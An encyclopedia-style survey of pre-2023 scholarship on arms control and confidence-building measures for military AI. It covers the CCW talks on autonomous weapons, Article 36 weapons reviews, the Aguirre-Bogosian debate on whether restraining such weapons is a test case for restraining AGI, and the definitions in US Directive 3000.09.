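# Military AI arms control and confidence-building measures in scholarship before 2023

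## Background: military AI, arms control and the Geneva forum

Military artificial intelligence (AI) means any use of AI by armed forces, from scheduling truck repairs to picking targets. Between about 2012 and 2022, lawyers, security scholars and AI researchers asked whether states could restrain some of these uses by agreement, as they had restrained poison gas, landmines and nuclear missiles. Most of the debate concerned autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. Their definition remains in dispute. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

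### What armed forces wanted AI for

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), sorted military AI by function. It can steer a tank, an aircraft or a swarm of drones without a human operator. It can also interpret information, as in Project Maven, a US military programme that set out to automate the analysis of drone video. Finally, it can support command by drawing forecasts from large datasets for officers or other algorithms to act on. Horowitz thought that militaries had fielded little of this and that none had yet used AI in a way that changed how it fought. He judged military AI to be at an earlier stage than tanks were when they first appeared in World War I.

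Some weapons already had autonomous functions by 2017, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published its survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The survey covered air defences, "active protection" systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. At the launch, SIPRI announced that autonomy in weapons was "already a reality". In the same year, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons were "not yet operational", though they expected them very soon. The two statements can be reconciled, because Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, an article for the Arms Control Association, treated existing automatic defences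 as marginal to the debate and pointed to experimental aircraft such as the American X-47B, the British Taranis and the French nEUROn. By 2021 the Dutch peace organisation PAX had shifted its concern to cheaper machines. Its report *Slippery Slope* (2021) warned that loitering munitions, among them the Turkish Kargu, risked becoming autonomous weapons.

Much military AI has no direct role in the use of force. *Modernizing Arms Control*, a 2020 study by Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), placed military uses of AI on a spectrum. At one end are uses common to any large organisation, such as translation, logistics and health monitoring; at the other are weapons and offensive cyber operations. Between them are decision-support systems, which classify sensor data, predict what an adversary will do or suggest targets. Diplomats had paid these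 systems little attention because a human still makes the final decision. The study considered this weak reassurance, because an officer who does not understand a system's limits may act on its mistakes, and militaries rarely test such software as strictly as they test weapons. Technology workers took notice sooner than diplomats, and in 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against their company's work on interpreting drone footage for the Pentagon.

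The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined contracts that China's armed forces made public between April and November 2020 and found that about 1.9 percent concerned AI or autonomy. It estimated that China's military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, with intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare and autonomous vehicles as the apparent priorities. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Horowitz and Paul Scharre likewise judged military spending on AI modest and its adoption closer to the earlier spread of computers than to an arms race. These judgments reflect conditions at the time. A later study, *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, had enough publicly reported systems to compare the two countries' use of AI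 in generating targets, intercepting missiles, controlling fire, running swarms and conducting cyber operations.

### Why scholars refused to call AI a weapon

Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote that "AI is not a weapon, it is an enabling technology". Horowitz compared it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Like them, AI is a general-purpose technology, which has many uses and improves many other technologies. For example, recognising objects in images is much the same task whether the images come from a family holiday or a drone.

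Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* how this complicates arms control. Civilian firms develop AI and spread it widely, so it is hard to contain, and many states would have to comply with any limit. A limit would also be hard to define. A ban on AI would be less clear to a soldier than a ban on gas. It would resemble a late nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industry, under which someone would have had to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops. Yet governments of that period did try to regulate specific industrial products, including submarines, aircraft and exploding bullets, and sometimes succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth concluded that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that limits on specific uses might work.

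Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe complained in *Engines of power* that scholars of military innovation compare AI to electricity but then treat it as if it were an aircraft carrier. They argued that general-purpose technologies differ because they are pervasive, keep improving and combine with other technologies. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected in *Imaginaries of omniscience* to treating AI as a single thing, arguing that the word is a marketable shorthand for a collection of statistical techniques. On either view, negotiators would need a narrower subject than "AI".

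### Arms control and the life of a weapon

Arms control consists of agreements by which states limit the development, production, fielding or use of weapons. These agreements may be treaties, informal arrangements or tacit understandings. Scharre and Lamberth count the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed over neutron bombs as a tacit understanding. Arms control requires agreement because, as Altmann pointed out in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, no authority above states regulates their armaments the way a government regulates civilian technology.

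An agreement can take hold at different points in a weapon's life, and many agreements cover several at once.

| Stage | What states restrain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | The spread of the materials and knowledge behind a weapon | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Development | Turning that knowledge into a weapon | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Production | Manufacture | Anti-personnel mine ban treaty (1997) |
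| Stockpiles | The number of weapons a state may hold | US–Soviet START treaty on nuclear arms (1991) |
| Use | Employment in war | Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological weapons (1925) |

Limits can extend from one stage to another over time. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons CCW*, a factsheet from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, says that states outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925 but extended the ban to development, production and stockpiling only in 1972 and 1993. With AI, the early stages are harder to limit. Persi Paoli and colleagues doubted that a government could enforce export controls on algorithms, but thought controls on chips, or on the machines that make them, more practical.

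They also say that arms control should remove incentives to strike first and lower the risk of escalation (stability), make military operations less hazardous (safety), keep conduct within the law (legality), and give states enough reason to comply (efficacy). AI makes stability and safety harder to separate, because an accident may itself be the escalation if two automated systems react to each other in a way neither side foresaw. Strategists have usually thought of escalation as something a government chooses and of accidents as a separate, technical matter.

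### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that one or more states take to build trust and prevent unintended war. CBMs usually work by making states more open and predictable. For example, states may notify one another of military exercises, exchange information, keep a hotline or agree on how their forces should behave when they meet.

Arms control bans or caps weapons or restricts their use, whereas a confidence-building measure (CBM) need not limit a country's development or adoption of AI at all, as Puscas (2022) noted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. She added that such measures are voluntary and cannot replace binding treaties. Jozef Goldblat, who wrote a standard handbook, observed that "arms control" at first meant rules for limiting mainly nuclear competition and later came to cover almost any military restraint,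 including efforts to build confidence through openness. In that wide sense a CBM is a kind of arms control, but writers on military AI generally keep the terms apart, because CBMs appealed to them as measures that states might accept even if they were unwilling to accept limits.

### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980. The record of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, to give the treaty most of its full name, shows that it entered into force in December 1983 and now has 128 parties. The main text is a framework: it says how states join and how they can add to the treaty, and it bans nothing itself. The bans and restrictions sit in five protocols:

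- Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which the parties amended in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV (1995) bans lasers designed to blind people permanently.
- Protocol V (2003) deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

States join each protocol separately. As of July 2023, 119 had accepted Protocol I and 97 had accepted Protocol V, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Campaigners against autonomous weapons turned to the CCW because any party may propose a new protocol on a weapon the existing ones do not cover. The laser protocol had also set a precedent by banning a weapon before anyone had used it. A Group of Governmental Experts has continued the talks on autonomous weapons since 2017.

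The parties to the CCW decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that this is weaker than unanimity, because a state may let a text pass while putting its reservations on record. But a single formal objection is enough to stop a text. Ebo and Prizeman, both UN disarmament officials, credit the rule with keeping militarily important states in the discussion, including some that see no need for new rules, but say it has also made substantive progress difficult.

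States frustrated by slow progress in the CCW have negotiated elsewhere. When its first review conference could not agree on comprehensive measures against anti-personnel mines, Canada convened a separate effort that led to the 1997 mine ban treaty. The Oslo conference that negotiated the treaty's text could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. Delay in the CCW over cluster munitions helped start a similar process a decade later. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, recommends the same route for autonomous weapons but acknowledges that such a treaty would not at first bind the largest military powers.

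According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, the CCW has no means of verification or enforcement and no formal procedure for complaints about compliance. Scharre and Lamberth did not consider this a fatal flaw, because states can sometimes monitor one another by their own means, as Washington and Moscow did with satellites. The gap is more serious for software, which satellites cannot photograph. The CCW's subject matter is also narrower than military AI. Puscas warned in 2022 that the expert group's talks, whatever their result, could not address the full range of risks from military uses of AI.

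### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, covers a new weapon even if no treaty names it. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the rules that apply to the weapon itself. The weapon must not be of a kind that causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Forces must be able to direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. States may not use means of warfare that they expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899, refers states to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no rule fits.

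For each attack, commanders must also distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Using a weapon that is lawful in itself can therefore still be unlawful in some circumstances.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine in advance whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", as quoted by the ICRC. Reviewers first look for a specific ban, then apply the general rules, and consider both the weapon's design and its expected use. They must also review a weapon again if the military modifies it after an earlier review, which could happen often with software. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal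 Review*, notes that Article 36 is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime.

The duty has obvious gaps as a check on military AI. The protocol leaves the procedure to each state, and ICRC's *Review of new weapons* reported that only a few countries were known to have a formal one. Governments often keep the results secret. Persi Paoli and colleagues proposed that states agree to count decision-support systems as "means or methods of warfare", which would bring them under review. They also saw a practical obstacle, because developers of civilian AI rely heavily on field trials, which a military cannot readily hold for a system meant for war.

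### Who wrote about it

Disarmament lawyers and campaigners came to the subject through the humanitarian treaties. PAX and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted binding rules, preferably before the weapons spread. PAX's *Where to draw the line* (2017) catalogued systems with growing autonomy to show that little time was left. Academic lawyers were often more reserved. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof examined past weapons bans to find out why some had held and others had failed, and Scharre and Lamberth later built on their work.

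Security scholars at think tanks and UN institutes worried more about accidents and crises between major powers. They wrote for defence ministries as much as for diplomats and tended to favour modest steps. CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) records a March 2021 panel with Horowitz, Helen Toner of CSET and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR.

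A smaller number of authors came from research on advanced AI and saw weapons as one part of a larger problem. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues focused mainly on how AI developers could prove claims about their own systems, but they also urged AI researchers to work with arms control experts on autonomous weapons. Dafoe (2022) ranked security competition between great powers among the hardest dynamics to govern and thought it could create risks to human survival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) renews the appeal to researchers, calling on them to develop verification methods and revive the kind of meeting at which scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. These circles shared some people and funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much research on the dangers of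 advanced AI, helped fund Scharre and Lamberth's study.

The main works of the period, in order:

- 2012: Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, an early call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first public national policy on autonomy in weapons.
- 2015: Watts and Crootof published their studies of what makes a weapon easy or hard to ban.
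- 2017: SIPRI surveyed existing autonomy in weapons, and Altmann and Sauer analysed its effect on strategic stability.
- 2018: Horowitz set out the case for treating AI as an enabling technology.
- 2019: Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, urged Germany to define "human control" before pressing for an international ban. Matthijs Maas drew lessons for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons.
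- 2020: Besides the UNIDIR study and the paper by Brundage and colleagues, Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) whether Cold War CBMs could be adapted to AI.
- 2021: Horowitz and Scharre proposed specific CBMs. GCSP's *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* (2021), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, considered measures for autonomous weapons within a European security organisation.
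- 2022: Puscas opened a UNIDIR project on CBMs for AI, and in October Scharre and Lamberth published their history of attempts at arms control, from ancient prohibitions on poison to cluster munitions.

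## The argument that military AI is a test case for restraining advanced AI

The Geneva talks also mattered to researchers who worried mainly about advanced AI. They expected that governments would one day have to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and that rival powers would have to cooperate to do so. They saw autonomous weapons as an early, smaller version of this problem, so how states handled the weapons would matter for AGI as well as for war.

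### Practice, precedent and evidence

Writers used the idea of a test case in different senses, often without separating them. Governing autonomous weapons might give diplomats, officers and scientists practice in working together, and they would keep the contacts they made. It might set a precedent, a rule or principle that states could later extend to AGI. Or it might provide evidence of what states are willing to accept.

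One of these claims can be true without the others. People can get practice even from talks that fail, but a precedent requires an agreement, and a bad agreement could discourage governments from making another. Any outcome can provide evidence, but the evidence is useful only if restraining military AI is similar enough to restraining advanced AI.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020) that the exact rules for autonomous weapons might not matter much. He thought the value lay in getting governments, militaries, scientists and campaigners used to reaching agreements, which would build "institutional muscle memory". He pointed out that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grew out of relationships formed while working against landmines and cluster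 munitions. He also said the stakes of autonomous weapons might be big but were not existential.

His host, Lucas Perry, made the claim about evidence by asking how the world will deal with the subtler problems of later systems if it cannot agree that AI should not make the decision to kill. If autonomous weapons are an easy case, failure to restrain them is a bad sign for harder cases, but success would be little evidence that those can be solved, since states might accept an easy limit and refuse a hard one.

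Allan Dafoe made a more guarded claim about precedent in his 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*. He described many near-term security problems, including autonomous weapons, as "lite" versions of the problems that transformative AI might bring, and thought solutions to them might later serve as a foundation. But he recommended engaging with them only to the extent that the problems or their solutions were similar.

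Dafoe also listed conditions that make cooperation on transformative AI more likely. Cooperation is easier when the parties see a strong common interest in agreement, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, lose little if a rival cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. He thought AI did badly on the last four. Governments might still see a strong common interest if they came to believe that an unrestrained race threatened everyone's survival. Autonomous weapons share AGI's difficulties with definition and verification, but few governments regard them as a threat to survival. States that refuse to limit the weapons might therefore still limit AGI, so failure in Geneva is weaker evidence against restraining AGI than Perry's question implies. The evidence is weaker still because the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state may have caused the failure.

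### Aguirre's argument

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, set out the test-case argument at length in November 2020. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, addressed the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. He had the impression that many of them doubted the importance of autonomous weapons. His argument rests on four premises:

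1. Autonomous weapons and AGI raise similar problems.
2. Restraining AGI will take cooperation between rival military powers, and the methods and institutions for it are unlikely to arise quickly or from nowhere.
3. Civilian bodies that work on AI are not building them, because they leave out military questions to make agreement easier.
4. Autonomous weapons are the easiest place for military powers to begin, because researchers and the public oppose them and few organised interests defend them.

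He concluded that an agreement would set a powerful precedent for avoiding an AI race and would put at least some limit on which decisions people may hand to machines.

Aguirre supported the first premise by listing parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Both invite races in which a state can lose by staying out, or by taking part if the competition leaves everyone in more danger. Both are likely to involve secrecy and difficulty with control. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit predictability, so a military that expects to fight other machines has a reason to make its own less predictable. The danger from both technologies comes first from their incompetence and later from their competence. The parallel is looser for the role of the state, since Aguirre called military involvement inevitable for autonomous weapons and possible for AGI.

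Aguirre had written that a treaty would set a precedent by showing states that cooperation serves their own interests. One reader objected that arms races often resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so both can arm even when they know mutual restraint would be better. Aguirre agreed that he had put the point badly. The useful precedent would then be a mechanism that makes restraint stable, such as inspection or penalties. The CCW has neither and was an unlikely place to develop such a mechanism.

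There was also an alternative to the third premise. Aguirre wrote that the OECD, standards bodies and the European Union could come to govern AI but avoided questions of military power. The essay *Artificial intelligence and international security* proposes nearly the reverse order, in which governments and other parties would first develop principles, standards and tools around civilian AI, and binding military norms would follow. Kyle Bogosian, Aguirre's most persistent critic, likewise thought that states would find it easier to agree on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity, all of which affect military power anyway. Aguirre needed a test case that mattered to militaries but on which agreement was achievable. He doubted that Bogosian's alternatives would be easier, and added that agreement on them would prove little because hardly anyone cared about them.

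### How far researchers opposed the weapons

Aguirre wrote that the "vast majority" of AI researchers and developers strongly opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons. He cited a poll of leading researchers in which the principle against such a race received the most support of any of the Asilomar Principles, a set of AI guidelines from a 2017 conference.

Two open letters are the best-known evidence. Researchers published the first in July 2015, calling for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Toby Walsh, who helped publish it, reported in The Conversation soon afterwards that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed. He stressed that they did not object to defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun, which protects ships from missiles. The second letter went to the CCW in August 2017, as its talks moved to a Group of Governmental Experts.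 Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts signed it.

Haydn Belfield (2020) reports in *Activism by the AI Community* that 4,500 researchers had signed the first letter by 2020. Belfield also collected estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide, which ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, so the signatories would make up between 1.5 and 20 percent of the field. The comparison is rough, because the letter also drew roboticists and gathered names over several years. The letters show that a large and prominent group publicly opposed the weapons, but they don't show what most AI specialists thought.

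Other evidence was mixed. A reader of Aguirre's post cited a CSET survey in which AI researchers were more willing to work with the US Department of Defense than public protests suggested. According to another comment, few people had answered the survey and it had not asked directly about autonomous weapons. On public opinion, Aguirre cited one survey in which 61 percent opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them, and a European poll in which 73 percent favoured a treaty. He acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both and that opinion on the subject could easily shift.

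Belfield was more interested in whether researchers could act on their views. He argued that they had influence as recognised experts, and that they also had bargaining power. AI companies depended on scarce, highly trained staff, and firms that sell to consumers feared bad publicity. After employees protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven. Two months earlier, 50 researchers had said they would boycott the Korean university KAIST over a centre it ran with an arms company, and the university soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. In Bogosian's account, however, KAIST had denied ever planning such work, so the boycott may have led the university to clarify its plans without changing them.

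Belfield also described American researchers as "veto players", people whose consent is needed for a change. Governments and company managers had assumed they could settle military collaboration between themselves, but employees also had a say. He thought this would probably continue, but left open whether demand for specialists would keep up with supply and whether the community would stay united. Universities were training many more specialists, which could weaken each one's position, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might not share the older group's views. A rival network that favoured military work might be more united.

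Belfield treated the campaign against autonomous weapons as one of several causes, alongside AI safety and ethics, for which the same community used open letters, boycotts and private talks with officials. He did not claim that it was a rehearsal for restraining AGI. His evidence supports the claim that the campaign gave researchers practice, but states had learned much less from it. Belfield acknowledged that the community had not secured a ban or stopped military research.

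### Whether the interests behind the weapons would stay weak

Aguirre thought that arms makers would dislike any limit but that few, if any, yet earned money from weapons that a treaty might prohibit. He expected them to find other business selling defences against autonomous weapons. A reader objected that such defences sell only if people fear the weapons, so the companies selling them would also have a reason to oppose a treaty. Aguirre conceded this and made the narrower argument that most arms makers stood to lose possible future income, which they would defend less fiercely than present income.

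Bogosian, replying to Aguirre, argued that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy subject for negotiation in 2020, but that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Defence companies could lobby for the weapons, and governments could come to see them as necessary for national security.

Aguirre's defence of another part of his case made this problem worse. Bogosian had observed that three years after FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones hunt people down, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly. This suggested that they were neither easy to make nor very useful. Aguirre cited the Turkish Kargu and other loitering munitions as signs that lethal autonomous weapons were both easy to make and useful. But such weapons soon acquire defenders, so the more urgent the danger, the less the weapons resemble the easy first case that the fourth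 premise describes.

Later events supported Bogosian's forecast. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that deployed weapon systems already containing AI include aerial drones, uncrewed ships and submarines, and systems for coordinating a battle. It concludes that deployment has outpaced regulation. Aguirre most wanted to prohibit small drones that hunt people, and many of these systems fall outside that class. But they give more companies and armed services an interest in keeping any rule narrow.

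Bogosian wrote in 2017 that research on arms control gave mixed results and that arms control seemed to work only for weapons that are not vital to national security. If so, an agreement on autonomous weapons would mainly show that states did not consider them vital. It would be weak evidence that states would restrain AGI, which governments might value more than any weapon.

### What a ban would be practice for

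Bogosian's main objection to the test-case idea was that banning autonomous weapons would be practice for the wrong goal. "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI," he wrote. He thought the aim should be safe and responsible development, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would waste a chance to learn how to build dangerous systems well.

Bogosian had already described the alternative in 2017, with military AI as a test case for engineers instead of diplomats. Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, argued that militaries would demand unusual reliability from machines built to kill, and that ethics panels and international watchdogs would be watching. Engineers could develop testing methods for military AI and apply them to civilian AI. In *On AI weapons* (2019), published under the name kbog, he added that campaigns for a ban might still raise safety standards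 by signalling alarm, but that campaigning directly for better standards would achieve more.

Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon. He said militaries could still learn from non-lethal systems and from defences against drones, and society could work out in other areas, such as the courts, which grave decisions to leave to machines. He saw an opportunity for hostile powers to agree which decisions nobody should delegate, and then to enforce that agreement.

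Both skills would be useful, and Dafoe's agenda suggests how much of the second negotiators could learn from a weapons treaty. He described four kinds of international agency that might help states avoid an AI race. The weakest would set safety standards so that everyone knew what compliance meant. The next would also verify compliance and authorise sanctions, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology directly. Negotiators who defined a prohibited drone would practise setting a common standard, but they would practise verification or enforcement only if the treaty provided for them.

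The two men also disagreed about which earlier treaty to learn from. Bogosian raised the 1997 mine ban, since a landmine is in a sense a simple autonomous weapon, and asked whether anyone had learned much from it that would help with coordination on AGI. He was unsure himself and later called it a rich subject to explore. Aguirre considered it the wrong comparison and preferred the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, from which he thought the world had learned something about governing a dangerous technology.

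The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AGI in one important way, because states gave up a use of biology while keeping the science and the industry. But it is a less reassuring model than Aguirre suggested, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Scharre's remark about the origins of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots partly answers Bogosian's point about landmines, since the people who won the landmine ban gained experience that they applied to later weapons. Nobody had shown that this experience would carry over from weapons to AGI.

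### Companies, goodwill and bad laws

Aguirre posted the same essay on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI safety, where it drew different objections. One commenter put the chance at 30 percent or more that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from people trying to automate science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and said treaties about warfare did not seem an obvious tool for that situation. Aguirre largely agreed. He said that if companies developed AGI and governments played a minor part, work on weapons would be less relevant and the OECD would matter more. Since nobody knew what would happen, he wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

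This reply preserves the argument but makes it conditional. Controlling the weapons is good practice for a world in which states race to build AGI or at some point take control of it from companies. Dafoe had written of the second possibility that a state might seek to control and close off AI research once it regarded general AI as a critical military or economic asset. In either case, a relevant precedent would still have to cover the companies, and a treaty between armed forces does not.

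The same commenter feared that a campaign for a complicated and ineffective treaty would use up goodwill. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack, for instance, might achieve nothing if that person pressed "confirm" without understanding the machine's choices. AI companies subject to a pointless rule would resist the next one. Aguirre saw no reason to think that the supply of goodwill was fixed and expected each agreement to make others easier, though he allowed that goodwill might be used up, like political capital.

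Another commenter went further and argued that most regulation does more harm than good, because legislators have to keep rules simple, interest groups learn to profit from them, and abolishing a rule is harder than passing it. He also worried that FLI would lose the trust it needed to be heard on AGI if it pushed for a poor rule on weapons, which would make the weapons campaign a test of the campaigners themselves. He concluded that an organisation that wanted influence later should be very selective now.

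Aguirre replied that having no policy was not an option, because militaries would adopt some policy on autonomous weapons whether or not outsiders contributed. He argued that the proper comparison was with agreements not to develop or use particular weapons, rather than with domestic regulation, and noted that the ban on biological weapons had left the biotechnology industry healthy and probably better regarded. His critics accepted that arms control differs from ordinary regulation but thought the two would fail in similar ways. They wanted to see a workable text before the campaign, but Aguirre's essay offered only candidate provisions. He proposed to prohibit small anti-personnel drones, leave most defensive systems alone and negotiate over everything in between.

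Researchers could in principle settle the disagreement over goodwill by checking whether states that sign one arms agreement become more or less willing to sign others. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on this.

### The stakes in numbers

Aguirre also argued that autonomous weapons were dangerous enough to justify work on controlling them, chiefly because they could make nuclear war more likely. The case needed this second argument because, if the work were useful only as practice for restraining AGI, people worried about AGI might do better to work on AGI directly.

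He compared two ways of fighting the same war. With human soldiers, *N* of them die, and there is a probability *Pₙ* that the fighting leads to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. With autonomous weapons no soldiers die, but the probability of nuclear war is *Pᵧ*. Expected deaths are *N* + *PₙM* with soldiers and *PᵧM* with machines. The machines therefore cost an additional

(*Pᵧ* − *Pₙ*)*M* − *N*

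lives. Aguirre first printed the result as (*Pᵧ* − *Pₙ*)(*M* − *N*), and a reader corrected him. The slip matters, because by the printed formula any increase in the risk of nuclear war, however tiny, counts against the machines. By the correct one the increase has to exceed *N*/*M*. If a war would kill 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war one billion people, the threshold is 1 in 20,000.

Aguirre used estimates that put the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at 0.5 to 20 percent, and worldwide deaths in its first year at one to seven billion. He then supposed that autonomous weapons raised the chance by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 percent. This gives 500,000 to 140 million additional expected deaths, and he rounded the upper figure to 150 million.

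Bogosian calculated that if automation cut the roughly 87,000 annual deaths in conflicts involving states by a quarter for 30 years, it would save 652,500 lives (87,000 × 0.25 × 30). He also noted that multiplying Aguirre's highest figures together, or his lowest, produces implausible extremes. With middle values of 10 percent and four billion deaths, the loss comes to 40 million lives.

| Chance of nuclear war | Deaths if it happens | Added expected deaths if the chance rises by a tenth | Rise in the chance that would cancel 652,500 saved lives |
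|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% |

The percentages in the last column are relative, like Aguirre's figure of a tenth. The saved lives outweigh the added risk only in the top row. The result depends on how much autonomous weapons change the chance of nuclear war, and Bogosian's assumption about lives saved hardly affects it. Even if automation prevented all 87,000 deaths every year for 30 years, it would save 2.6 million people, far fewer than 40 million. Bogosian accepted that the risk of nuclear war mattered much more than the direct effects, but he thought a rise of a tenth was too pessimistic.

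Neither Aguirre nor Bogosian had measured it, and they disagreed about the mechanism. Aguirre expected opposing machines to react to each other unpredictably and too fast for people to step in. Bogosian granted in 2019 that violence might escalate faster, but he thought governments would find it easier to settle an incident that destroyed only equipment, since they can pay compensation for lost machines. He also thought an enemy would hesitate to launch a surprise attack on forces that react instantly. If these effects were strong enough, autonomous weapons would lower the chance of nuclear war, and both terms of the calculation would favour them.

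Aguirre's calculation also compares a world with autonomous weapons to one without any, which no treaty could achieve. He wanted to begin by prohibiting small drones that attack people. But the escalation he described involves machines fighting other machines, and for those he suggested looser agreements on matters such as human control and proliferation. A first treaty could therefore succeed and still leave most of the nuclear risk in his calculation in place.

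Aguirre separately argued that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction. If drones cost $100 each, half of them found their targets and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Bogosian objected that drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres and that most people are indoors at any given time. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin estimated that enough $30 drones to kill everyone would cost at least $300 billion before delivery. He concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to threaten human survival but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

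In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022) used a lower threshold of at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They still judged that swarms were unlikely to reach it soon, because production limits and costs made them uncompetitive with existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw a much greater danger in AI that militaries use in, around or against nuclear forces. They also observed that researchers on catastrophic risk had often studied earlier military technologies for lessons about advanced AI, but had paid little attention to whether military AI could itself cause a catastrophe.

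## What exactly would be restrained: autonomy, human control and AI

Aguirre and his critics argued about "autonomous weapons" without always having the same weapons in mind, and governments have had the same problem. A warship's missile defence and a landmine are autonomous weapons under some definitions but not others. A state that signs a limit needs to know which of its weapons the limit covers. Negotiators can define the weapons by the machine itself, the part a person plays in using it, the kind of target it attacks or the technology inside it, and each definition covers a different set of weapons.

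### Definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, and it applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

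The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that a person has selected. The weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as a person decides what to attack. The category includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the intended target.

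The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or unarmed drones. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and commanders may use supervised ones to defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided the weapons do not select people as targets. For most other uses, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive every condition except the legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive but kept its definition of an autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

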